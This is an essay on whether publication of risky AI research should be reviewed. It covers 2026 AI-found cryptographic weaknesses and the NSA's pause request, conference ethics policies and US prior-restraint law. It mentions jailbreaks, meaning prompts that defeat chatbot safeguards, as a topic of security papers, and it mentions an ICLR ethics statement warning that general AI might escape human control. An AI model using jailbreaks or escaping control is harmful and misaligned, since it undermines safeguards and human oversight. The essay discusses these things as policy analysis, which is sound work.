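| Immediate danger | None, according to outside cryptographers | None to the public, according to the companies |

The withheld findings seem to have come up first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics.

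The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, citing people familiar with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the companies nor the agency had confirmed it by then. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before any rumours about broken encryption.

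Anthropic gave its lattice results to several outside cryptographers on November 16, and the rumours began about ten days later. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries. The next day *Nature* asked in a headline whether AI had cracked internet encryption, while noting that the breakthrough was only a rumour. By the weekend people were speculating that RSA-2048, a widely used standard, had been broken.

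On November 29 an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members advise on how to disclose cryptographic breaks. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and many readers took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce something terrible. The engineer had to explain that the post wasn't an announcement. On the same day the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew of Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted a scrambled version of its title, which other people had unscrambled by the next morning.

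Anthropic published the papers that evening. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day and found that the new method was important in theory. Against the standards in use, however, it would need vastly more computation than known attacks, which were already far from feasible. CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

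The reassurance covered only the lattice papers. On December 2 the NSA urged the owners of systems holding classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained in a joint statement with two other US bodies that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

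On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted a joint statement. They said they would withhold the exact dates of the discoveries as well as their methods. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

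### What the delay gained and what it cost

The delay for the lattice papers lasted two weeks. It gave independent experts time to read the work and publish their assessment alongside it, although nobody needed the time for repairs. If Anthropic had posted the papers on November 16 without an outside opinion, readers would have had to judge for themselves whether a result with an alarming title threatened the security of their bank accounts.

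The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the delay had done more harm than good. He argued that the paper had never needed "responsible disclosure" and that everyone who kept it secret had caused unnecessary panic, which he called shameful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in the newsletter thezvi, replies that people were blaming Anthropic for other people's coverage and were wrong to assume nothing was going on just because this result was harmless. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also blames the breathless commentary and wishes everyone had waited.

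Glazer is right that the secrecy fed the rumours, but it is easier to call a result harmless after experts have checked it. The mistake was probably to say nothing in the meantime. A short notice that lattice results were under review, with a publication date and a statement that they posed no known practical threat, would have revealed little. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* compares the case with that of asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance that it would hit Earth at 2.8%, then cut the figure to 0.001% a week later. The agency published each estimate with its date, so the public could see the estimates change as the evidence improved.

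Chris Peikert, a cryptographer and CIRG member, had suggested another remedy before the rumours started. He wanted AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. Cryptographers who know that a strong model spent months attacking a system without breaking it have some reason to trust the system and to doubt rumours about it.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the withheld findings, because a published method could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak systems. The notice also led Google and Mozilla to announce on December 3 that they would move away from one widely used standard, and NIST to say it would retire older ones sooner than planned. But nobody knows yet how many organisations will replace their encryption before someone else finds the same weaknesses. Replacing it also won't protect messages that an adversary has already intercepted and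 stored.

The delay also put people outside the arrangement at a disadvantage. If VandeHei's chronology is right, officials knew of the problem for months while most hospitals, banks and software makers didn't. He reports, however, that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. In its warning, the NSA named no algorithms as broken, and neither did NIST. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that organisations working from hints will rush a change that needs careful planning and testing, and will disable important systems. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

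The secrecy was also incomplete. Within hours of the NSA's advice, the software developer Filippo Valsorda was inferring the likely target from the algorithms it singled out, and by December 4 several well-connected people had posted accounts of what was affected. Those accounts may be wrong, but the method appears to have stayed private. If officials had named the affected systems and kept the method secret, a hospital would have known what to replace first without relying on gossip, though attackers would also have learned where to look.

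Soghoian asks whether the NSA, the recipient of the notice, already knew of the weaknesses and had kept quiet in order to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it had. But the agency's job of protecting communications conflicts with its job of intercepting them, because fixing a weakness can make other people's messages harder to read. According to Wallerstein, one reason the government gave in the 1980s for restricting cryptography papers was that they might alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes. Soghoian says that the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it finds is tilted towards secrecy and probably does not cover weaknesses in mathematics at all. Sending notices to a civilian coordinator would reduce this conflict, although the coordinator would still need the NSA's expertise.

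### Goldwasser's argument and the reply

The day before the companies' joint statement, which cited her, MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research itself in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports close coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use. But she distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing the work that leads to them. She argues that confidence in a cryptographic system comes from surviving attacks by people who report what they find, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of companies. If legitimate researchers stop, their adversaries can carry on and find the same things.

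She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. That doesn't weaken the reasoning, which others share. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another MIT cryptographer and a CIRG member, argued that companies must set their models to look for weaknesses because it is better to find them before adversaries do.

The closest thing to a government reply is a fear, which VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. On this view, slowing the research would leave China less to steal, which could delay its progress even if it has good mathematicians of its own. Goldwasser's point that slowing research does not *prevent* rival discoveries is compatible with such a delay.

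How long a pause would delay rivals depends on how much they rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI companies are about six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It concludes that if American companies held back new models, Chinese progress would slow too. The estimate is for AI in general, and codebreaking could differ because a state can use its own mathematicians and classified methods. Even if the estimate holds for codebreaking, it suggests that a pause might gain several months. Large organisations have been planning to take years to replace their encryption, so on that timetable most of them would still be exposed when the delay ended.

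Goldwasser therefore seems to have the stronger argument about an indefinite pause. Her case is weaker against the NSA's narrower reported request to let a small, closely supervised team continue. Such a team could keep the defensive research going while leaving fewer people and computers to steal from. But this restriction would also exclude the academic cryptographers whose scrutiny she thinks makes the systems trustworthy. Her argument also doesn't require the companies to publish their methods now.

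### What a voluntary arrangement leaves untested

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to give notice. They rely on the weak cryptography, they employ security specialists, and they would have suffered badly if a careless publication had caused a crisis. A mandatory rule would matter most for authors who lack those reasons, such as a student who wants credit for a first result or a company that wants to embarrass a competitor. The events of 2026 provide no evidence about how such authors would behave, or whether they would know where to send a notice.

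It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that wants approval for its next model has a reason to go along with requests about its research. Still, neither company seems to have treated the NSA's request to stop as an order.

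An agency reviewing AI research would also face far more papers. In the early 1980s the NSA received a few dozen manuscripts in a field it understood better than anyone. If an agency received 20,000 AI papers a year and wanted changes to the same one in 20, it would have to negotiate over 1,000 papers. The share of worrying papers would probably be much lower, but someone would still have to read the rest or decide which ones to skip. For many AI safety flaws, no government agency has expertise comparable to the NSA's in codes, and the people who could repair them work for the company that built the system.

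The companies and the government also seem to have agreed on the question a publication rule would govern, since both wanted to keep the methods secret. A notice rule is hardest to keep when an author wants to publish on the agreed date and an agency believes the repair is far from ready. In 2026 there was no agreed date, and nobody outside the arrangement knows whether or when the methods will be published.

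## The case for leaving publication to researchers and their institutions

The third group opposes any mandatory rule, even one that only requires notice. Its members accept that some papers do harm, but they expect that such a rule would delay or suppress many more useful findings than dangerous ones.

The main argument for leaving publication to researchers and their institutions is that safeguards improve because outsiders publish the failures. In early 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly accepted conference papers on defending image-recognition systems against slightly altered pictures meant to fool them. Seven of the defences shared a weakness, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly. They posted their attacks online before the conference, so anyone planning to use one of these defences could learn of its flaws within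 weeks. The attacks endangered few people because the defences were experimental, but publishing an attack on a chatbot with millions of users carries more risk.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, considers openness particularly valuable when the stakes are high, because it lets others work on remedies and discuss harms the researchers overlooked.

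Authors could still publish under a notice rule, but they would first have to work out whether the rule covered their paper, and they could be penalized for getting it wrong. Opponents think many would drop a borderline project rather than hire a lawyer to find out.

### Why a reviewer would refuse too often

Suppose a paper on a failed safeguard has a 99% chance of preventing a $1 million loss, because companies read it and fix the fault, and a 1% chance of helping an attacker cause a $20 million loss. Publishing it is worth $790,000 on average. But the official who approves it gets no credit if the fault is fixed and faces an inquiry if an attacker uses the paper. Refusing, or asking for another month to review it, is safer for the official even if the chance of harm is one in 10,000. The companies that would have fixed the fault won't complain, because they don't know about it.

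The Partnership on AI describes the same incentive in companies' internal reviews, where it may be tempting to "err on the side of caution" and hold back research that is safe and useful. But a public authority's refusal binds everyone in the country, not only one employer's staff.

The record of reviewers gives this argument only limited support. The NSA wanted changes to only about one in 20 of the cryptography papers it saw in the early 1980s, and conference ethics reviewers have blocked almost no papers. But neither group had a veto, and neither was likely to be blamed for a paper it let through. The argument predicts that reviewers will restrict too much when they can block a paper and would be blamed for letting a harmful one through, and AI research has not yet had reviewers in that position.

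### Who pays for delay

A three-month wait for clearance can be harder on a doctoral student, who may have one important result and a grant about to run out, than on a large company with ten projects under way. Conference deadlines can lengthen the delay. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) allowed no extensions for its January 2026 deadline, so if a rule had covered submissions, a clearance that arrived a day late would have delayed the author by months.

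The student could also lose credit for the discovery. NeurIPS, the other leading machine-learning conference, told reviewers in 2026 not to reject a submission because of similar work that appeared online after March 1. A rival's paper from February could still count against a student whose draft had been with a government reviewer since January. Researchers now protect themselves by posting a preprint, a dated public draft, and a review rule would take that protection away. An authority could settle who was first by recording when it received each draft, but that wouldn't help a student who needs a published paper to get a job.

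Small organisations have a related problem, since they can't afford a compliance department. The Partnership on AI raises this concern even about voluntary internal review, and warns that researchers may avoid the process if it is too cumbersome. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in advice to the Partnership, considered whether publication norms might create a "black market" for AI research. A legal ban would give people a stronger reason to use such a market than norms would.

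### Punishing harm afterwards

Opponents add that the law can already deal with people who publish in order to cause harm. A US federal statute makes it a crime to teach others to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, intending that they use the knowledge to commit a violent federal crime. In 1997 an American appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

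Both examples depend on intent. A researcher who honestly misjudges a paper would probably face no penalty under either. Opponents of review think that is right, because researchers would publish very little if honest mistakes were crimes. Supporters reply that honest mistakes are what they worry about.

### What self-governance consists of

Researchers, their employers and the conferences that publish their work could instead set their own rules. The fullest plan for this is Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes two recommendations to each of three groups.

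- Individual researchers should state what a paper contributes, why they did the work, what consequences they foresee and how much computing power they used. They should also make it normal to discuss harmful consequences.
- Research leaders should look for possible harm early in a project, when changing course is still cheap, and praise staff who find it.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and set up a separate review for risky papers.

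The Partnership also describes options between full release and not publishing. Authors can wait until protective measures are in place, announce a release date in advance, or hold back until another group is about to publish the same thing. They can share the work only with people who request it and qualify. In a staged release, they publish weaker versions first and watch how people use them.

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation, so it published the paper and the smallest version but withheld the largest. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

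OpenAI published its findings but held back the full GPT-2 model, and others could copy the work in the meantime. An undergraduate in Munich announced in June that he had reproduced the full model, then decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of about the same size. The absence of serious misuse may mean that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and it is impossible to tell which from this episode.

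OpenAI also delayed the GPT-3 paper in 2020. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, says the research team feared that attention to the model would speed up the field. The team filled the paper with analysis of the model's weaknesses and did not release the model. OpenAI then began selling access to GPT-3, which let everyone see how capable it was and undid the attempt to play it down.

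This shows both the strength and the weakness of laboratories' own publication policies. An employer, unlike a conference, can stop a paper before anyone posts it, but its commercial interests may favor either publishing or withholding the work. The Partnership on AI warns that a company could present a restrictive policy as responsible when the policy's purpose is to protect intellectual property. The same policy could also be used to hide a safety failure.

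### The conference rules of 2026

Conferences have the most developed public rules. At NeurIPS and ICML, technical reviewers flag papers that worry them, and ethics reviewers then comment. The authors can respond before the conference decides. NeurIPS (2026) says the process is not disciplinary or punitive. When it has rejected papers for gross violations of its code, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

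The table compares these two conferences with the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading computer-security conferences. It draws on the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers; ICML's call for papers, guidelines, and *Research Ethics*; and USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026).

| | NeurIPS | ICML | USENIX Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of possible harm | Authors fill in a checklist and consider negative effects, but need no separate section | A statement is compulsory, though a stock sentence is often enough | A compulsory appendix covers who might be affected and why the authors decided to publish |
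| Flaws in other people's systems | Authors should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure | No separate rule. The guidelines refer to the NeurIPS code | Authors should tell those responsible as soon as they find the flaw. The conference may reject a paper if they haven't done so before submitting and can't justify the delay |
| Risky models, code and data | Models with a high risk of misuse need safeguards, such as conditions on access | Authors should discuss direct risks and, where feasible, propose remedies | Authors must share their materials, but may withhold attack methods until defences are in place if they explain why |
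| Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds | The programme chairs, in extreme cases | The programme chairs, in extreme cases | The programme chairs, whom an ethics committee advises |
| Posting the paper online before review | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

USENIX in effect has a private notice rule. It accepts papers on "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, so an author with such a prompt would have to warn the company behind the chatbot or explain why not. An author who breaks the rule loses the publication but isn't fined, and the rule sets no waiting period. USENIX also tells authors that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical course. For 2027, USENIX (2026) asks reviewers to judge the ethics of both the research and its implications, and a paper may fail on either.

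The NeurIPS rule could give a company a veto over publication if authors follow a disclosure procedure that forbids publishing without the company's consent. USENIX avoids this by asking authors to notify the company without requiring them to accept its terms.

### What happened when NeurIPS asked about harm

Defenders of self-governance often claim that soft rules like these don't deter anyone. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, which in 2020 began to require a "broader impact statement" about how each paper might affect society. Critics had attacked several papers from the previous year's conference, including one on generating a person's face from a recording of their voice.

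Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for his whole dissertation. For the part on conferences, he drew on interviews with researchers, including one of the organisers of NeurIPS 2020. He also followed the debate on Twitter and made notes on 14 papers and their published reviews. These methods can show how the system worked and what some people thought of it, but not how often authors changed their behaviour.

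The ethics review stopped very few papers. In 2020 it examined 13 and led to four rejections, while the conference accepted about 1,900 papers. In 2021 it had 105 reviewers and led to one rejection and eight acceptances conditional on changes. The conference rejected nearly 7,000 papers on academic grounds that year.

The changes were mostly to wording. One paper presented a method for identifying chess players from their style of play, which could also help identify people from other behaviour. Its authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings first, and the conference accepted the paper. The GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had worried about publishing, won a best paper award in 2020. Shevlane concludes that the system mainly governed how researchers wrote about risk. Researchers would stop submitting to a conference that rejected half its papers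 as dangerous, so the conference could not often use rejection, its one powerful sanction.

Shevlane also found that authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics in their statements. An academic he calls Khal explained that authors want their papers accepted, so they avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer. Persuading a reviewer that a proof is correct is already hard, and an argument about ethics would make acceptance harder. Khal thought that authors therefore stuck to safe subjects such as climate change and unemployment. This finding rests mainly on his interview, although a few other people told Shevlane that company lawyers and publicists checked the statements from industry.

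One case from another conference, ICLR 2022, fits the explanation. Researchers who submitted a paper on training AI agents wrote in their ethics statement that artificial general intelligence might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked them to address the implications of their own paper. The researchers deleted the concern and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact. The reviewer had a point, since the paper alone was unlikely to cause such a disaster, but the complaint led the researchers to remove a warning about safety.

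The claim that soft rules have no chilling effect is therefore too strong. The NeurIPS requirement seems to have discouraged some authors from writing frankly about danger. Shevlane doesn't show that it stopped anyone from doing research or publishing a result, which would be more serious.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year and now tells reviewers to reward authors who are candid about possible harm. ICML still requires a statement, but in many cases it lets authors use bland wording that it supplies, which says that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

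Security researchers have had a similar experience with compulsory ethics sections. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. When USENIX made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Authors can therefore be rejected for overlooking a requirement that doesn't restrict what they may publish. More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them think about their work, but two junior researchers admitted copying the text from other papers or having a language model write it.

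### Authors who won't take part

The most serious weakness of self-governance is that it binds only people who agree to it. All three conferences let authors post their papers online before review, so an ethics reviewer may be assessing a finding that thousands of people have already read. Rejection then denies the author a conference publication, but the finding stays public. The author can also submit the paper to another conference. One researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

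Physicists faced the same problem before the Second World War. In 1939, a year before the secrecy over graphite, Leo Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia agreed to send papers on nuclear fission to *Physical Review*, which would record the date of receipt and postpone publication. This protected their claim to be first without revealing anything to Germany. Shevlane recounts that the scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

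Defenders reply that most researchers care a great deal about where they publish. Two of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed largely dismissed the worry that rejected papers appear elsewhere, because such papers have little influence and do little for a career. This is a good answer if the aim is to discourage careless research over time, but a poor one for a dangerous method, which an attacker can use wherever it is published.

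A better reply is that a national law has the same gap. It wouldn't have bound the French physicists, and today it wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory or someone who posts a paper anonymously. It would still reach domestic authors who ignore voluntary norms but would obey a statute, such as the two students at Brown. The value of reaching them depends, as with the unilateralist's curse, on how much harm their papers could do.

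Under self-governance, employers, universities and funders can also ask about danger before a project begins, as the Partnership on AI recommended, and make their approval a condition of support. But researchers have shown little interest in such advice. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had answered authors' ethical questions about their papers. It closed partly because few people used it, and one suggested reason was that the authors who most needed advice didn't realise they had a problem.

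## How courts treat rules that require permission to publish

In the United States, a law that bound authors who ignore voluntary norms would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Judges distrust rules that require permission to publish more than almost any other limit on speech. They have been most willing to accept such rules for people who agreed to have their writing reviewed in return for access to government secrets.

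### The test for stopping publication

In the autumn of 1927, the Minneapolis paper *The Saturday Press* published nine editions alleging, in antisemitic terms, that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging and that the chief of police took part in the graft. A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed this one permanently. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes considered it the essence of censorship that a publisher could print such charges again only by satisfying a judge that they were true and his motives good. The people accused in the paper could still sue its publisher for libel.

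Hughes allowed for exceptions. He thought nobody would question that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of troops. Judges in later national security cases have compared the facts before them with that example.

In 1971, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, which Daniel Ellsberg had leaked, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, six to three. In a short unsigned opinion, it said little more than that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint.

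All nine justices also wrote separately, and those in the majority disagreed about how heavy the burden is. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment never allowed such orders. William Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea. He objected even to the temporary orders that had delayed the articles while judges considered the evidence, because the government claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. Potter Stewart believed that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that releasing them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

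Only Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, but Stewart's phrase has become the usual statement of the test, and Mark and Scher use it in their analysis of AI research. White said he might have decided differently if Congress had expressly authorised orders against publication within suitable limits. He also thought the government could prosecute a newspaper after publication, even on facts that would not justify such an order. One statute he cited makes it a crime to publish classified information about the codes of the United States or a foreign government. An author who wins the right to publish may therefore still face prison, and White acknowledged that this risk might keep responsible newspapers from printing the most sensitive material.

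### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, a judge found that an article did meet the test. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates without using classified documents, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his explanation. In February 1979 an editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

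In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal district court in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction that stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by sparing its scientists some dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed the error for about a year. Warren counted speeding up a weapons program in this way as direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

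Warren saw several differences from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were historical, whereas Morland's article explained how a weapon works, and the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. Most importantly, Congress had passed a statute on this kind of information. Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which no later ruling could undo.

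Warren was uneasy about setting a precedent, and before issuing the order he proposed mediation. Two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge would try to agree on which passages the magazine should remove. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, partly because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree to mediation.

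In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. Officials had declassified two government reports by mistake, and the reports had been on open shelves in the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts the government called the essential secret. The lawsuit had also prompted the *Milwaukee Sentinel* to publish articles about how the bomb works. Warren, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, still refused. He couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read the reports, and he held that an official's error had not put them in the public domain. He considered the newspaper articles too speculative to matter.

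The government dropped the case that autumn after another newspaper printed a letter describing the bomb's design, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The courts had held up the article for about eight months, and no appeals court ever decided whether Warren was right.

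### Safeguards for a standing system of review

Injunctions such as Warren's apply to a particular publication. Under a standing system of review, every author has to submit work and wait, including the many whose work is harmless. Maryland had such a system for films until Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction and set out three conditions that a film censor must meet:

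1. The censor has to prove that the film is speech the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscenity. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it is harmless.
2. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the license or go to court. Any ban before a judge rules may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest time practicable.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

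Maryland's procedure met none of these conditions. The conditions mainly shift the burden of delay from the applicant to the official. A censor who cannot decide in time must allow the film to be shown or start a lawsuit, whereas under an ordinary licensing rule the applicant has to keep waiting.

A review board for AI papers would need at least these safeguards, but they probably wouldn't be enough. Brennan, who wrote the court's opinion in Freedman's case, explained in 1971 that the case was not relevant to the Pentagon Papers because it concerned obscenity, which the Constitution does not protect. Courts do protect scientific writing, so a board would also have to show that the government may suppress a finding at all. Judges have relaxed the safeguards for rules that don't depend on what people say, such as permits for using a public park, but a board that reads papers for danger is judging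 their content.

### A research contract with a veto

The closest precedent for such a board comes from artificial heart research. In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal agency, announced a five-year study of an implanted pump that helps a failing heart. Two institutions would each test it in ten patients and receive about $1.5 million. The contract could include a confidentiality clause requiring researchers to give the government 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. The contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, could object. The researchers could then file a written claim with the same officer, who would have another 60 days to decide it. After that, they could only sue, so a dispute could last 105 days before it reached a judge.

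Stanford University wanted the contract for Philip Oyer, a surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost 20 years, but refused the clause. Oyer feared that officials might silence him if he disagreed with the majority view of the results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Censorship Issue Stalls Research on Heart Device*. The institute withdrew its offer on August 31, 1990, and gave the contract to St. Louis University six days later, according to Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data*.

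Stanford sued, and in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the clause. Judge Harold Greene held that the clause was a prior restraint and that the First Amendment protects scientific debate just as it protects political speech.

The government's main argument was that it was paying for the research and could set the terms. *Rust v. Sullivan*, decided a few months earlier, supported this argument. In that case, the Supreme Court had upheld a rule against discussing abortion with patients in federally funded family planning clinics. Greene gave two reasons why *Rust* did not settle Stanford's case. First, clinic staff could still talk about abortion in their own time or in a separately funded programme, whereas Stanford's researchers could not discuss their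 preliminary findings anywhere without permission, no matter who paid for the occasion. Second, the Supreme Court had said in *Rust* that conditions on speech attached to government funding for universities must not be vague or too broad.

The clause failed that requirement. It covered "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could lead to wrong conclusions and so might threaten public health or safety, as well as findings that might have "adverse effects" on the public or the agency. Greene raised questions that the clause left unanswered: when a finding becomes validated, who would decide that a conclusion was wrong (the contracting officer apparently wasn't a scientist), how likely a threat to health had to be, and whether harm to the agency's reputation would count as an adverse effect.

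Greene reasoned that this vagueness would have a chilling effect. A careful researcher who can't tell what the clause forbids can be sure of obeying it only by getting the officer's approval before publishing anything. The officer could also block a report because of "any objections", however weak, so the clause's qualifying words gave researchers little protection. Greene inferred all this from the wording and cited no scientist who had held back a result.

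The government told the court that universities had been accepting the clause for about a dozen years, the Los Angeles Times reported. Even Stanford had accepted it a few times, which one of its lawyers called an oversight. This history may mean that the clause had done little harm, but it is at least as likely to mean that few universities would risk a large contract to challenge it.

The government's reasons for the clause were also weak. It wanted to combine both institutions' results before anyone announced them, and to protect patients from false hope. Greene replied that no official has authority to regulate citizens' hopes, and he saw no danger to public health from an experiment with 20 closely controlled devices. Officials would have a much better reason to object to an AI paper containing a working attack method. But a rule on findings that "could be misused" or "might threaten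 public safety" would still raise nearly all of Greene's questions.

At a hearing, the government conceded that it could not impose this kind of restraint on scientists whose research it did not fund through a grant or contract. Most AI research at private companies would be in this unfunded group. The concession is evidence of what the government's lawyers thought they could defend in 1991, but it doesn't bind the government in later cases, and Greene did not have to rule on the point. His decision also came from a single district court, so judges elsewhere may follow or ignore it.

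His reasoning has support elsewhere, however. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court relied on a similar distinction between limiting a funded programme and controlling what its recipients say outside it. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, an article about the bird flu papers, says it is unclear whether the government may require review of unclassified research as a condition of a grant, but that doing so is arguably unconstitutional. It says the case for restricting publication is clearest when officials have properly classified the research.

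Federal rules induce universities to set up institutional review boards, whose permission researchers need before they study human subjects, even if they only want to ask people about their political opinions. In *The New Censorship*, Hamburger (2004) argues that this is the licensing of speech that the First Amendment forbids, though he notes that another legal scholar, John Robertson, has defended the boards as constitutional. Universities have worked with the boards for decades. If US officials ever introduce a review rule for AI papers, a condition on funding may be the easiest way, because it needs no general ban on publishing and universities that object could lose money.

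### People who promised to submit their work

Courts have treated former intelligence officers very differently. When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, he signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its prior approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA's work in South Vietnam, without submitting it for approval. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court still awarded the government all his profits, including about $60,000 he had already received in advances.

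The majority reasoned that Snepp had signed freely, had held a position of trust, and was less able than the CIA to judge which details might expose a source. The agency's director had testified that books like Snepp's were making foreign sources nervous and that some had stopped cooperating. The three dissenters replied that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that Snepp had revealed none. But the majority also said that if Snepp had submitted the book and then rejected the agency's changes, the agency would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

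Five former officials sued the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, challenging their review systems as a whole. Melvin Goodman said the CIA had taken 11 months to review one of his books. Richard Immerman said that after he appealed, he was able to publish roughly 80% of the material reviewers had first cut. Others described articles they had decided not to write.

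In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit let the officials sue because the rules might deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, but it ruled against them. The court reasoned that they had given up most of their right to object by signing the agreements, and that the review systems were a reasonable way to protect national security. The agencies set targets for review times, such as 30 days at the CIA, but no binding deadlines. The court thought a few slow reviews of books did not make the whole system unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

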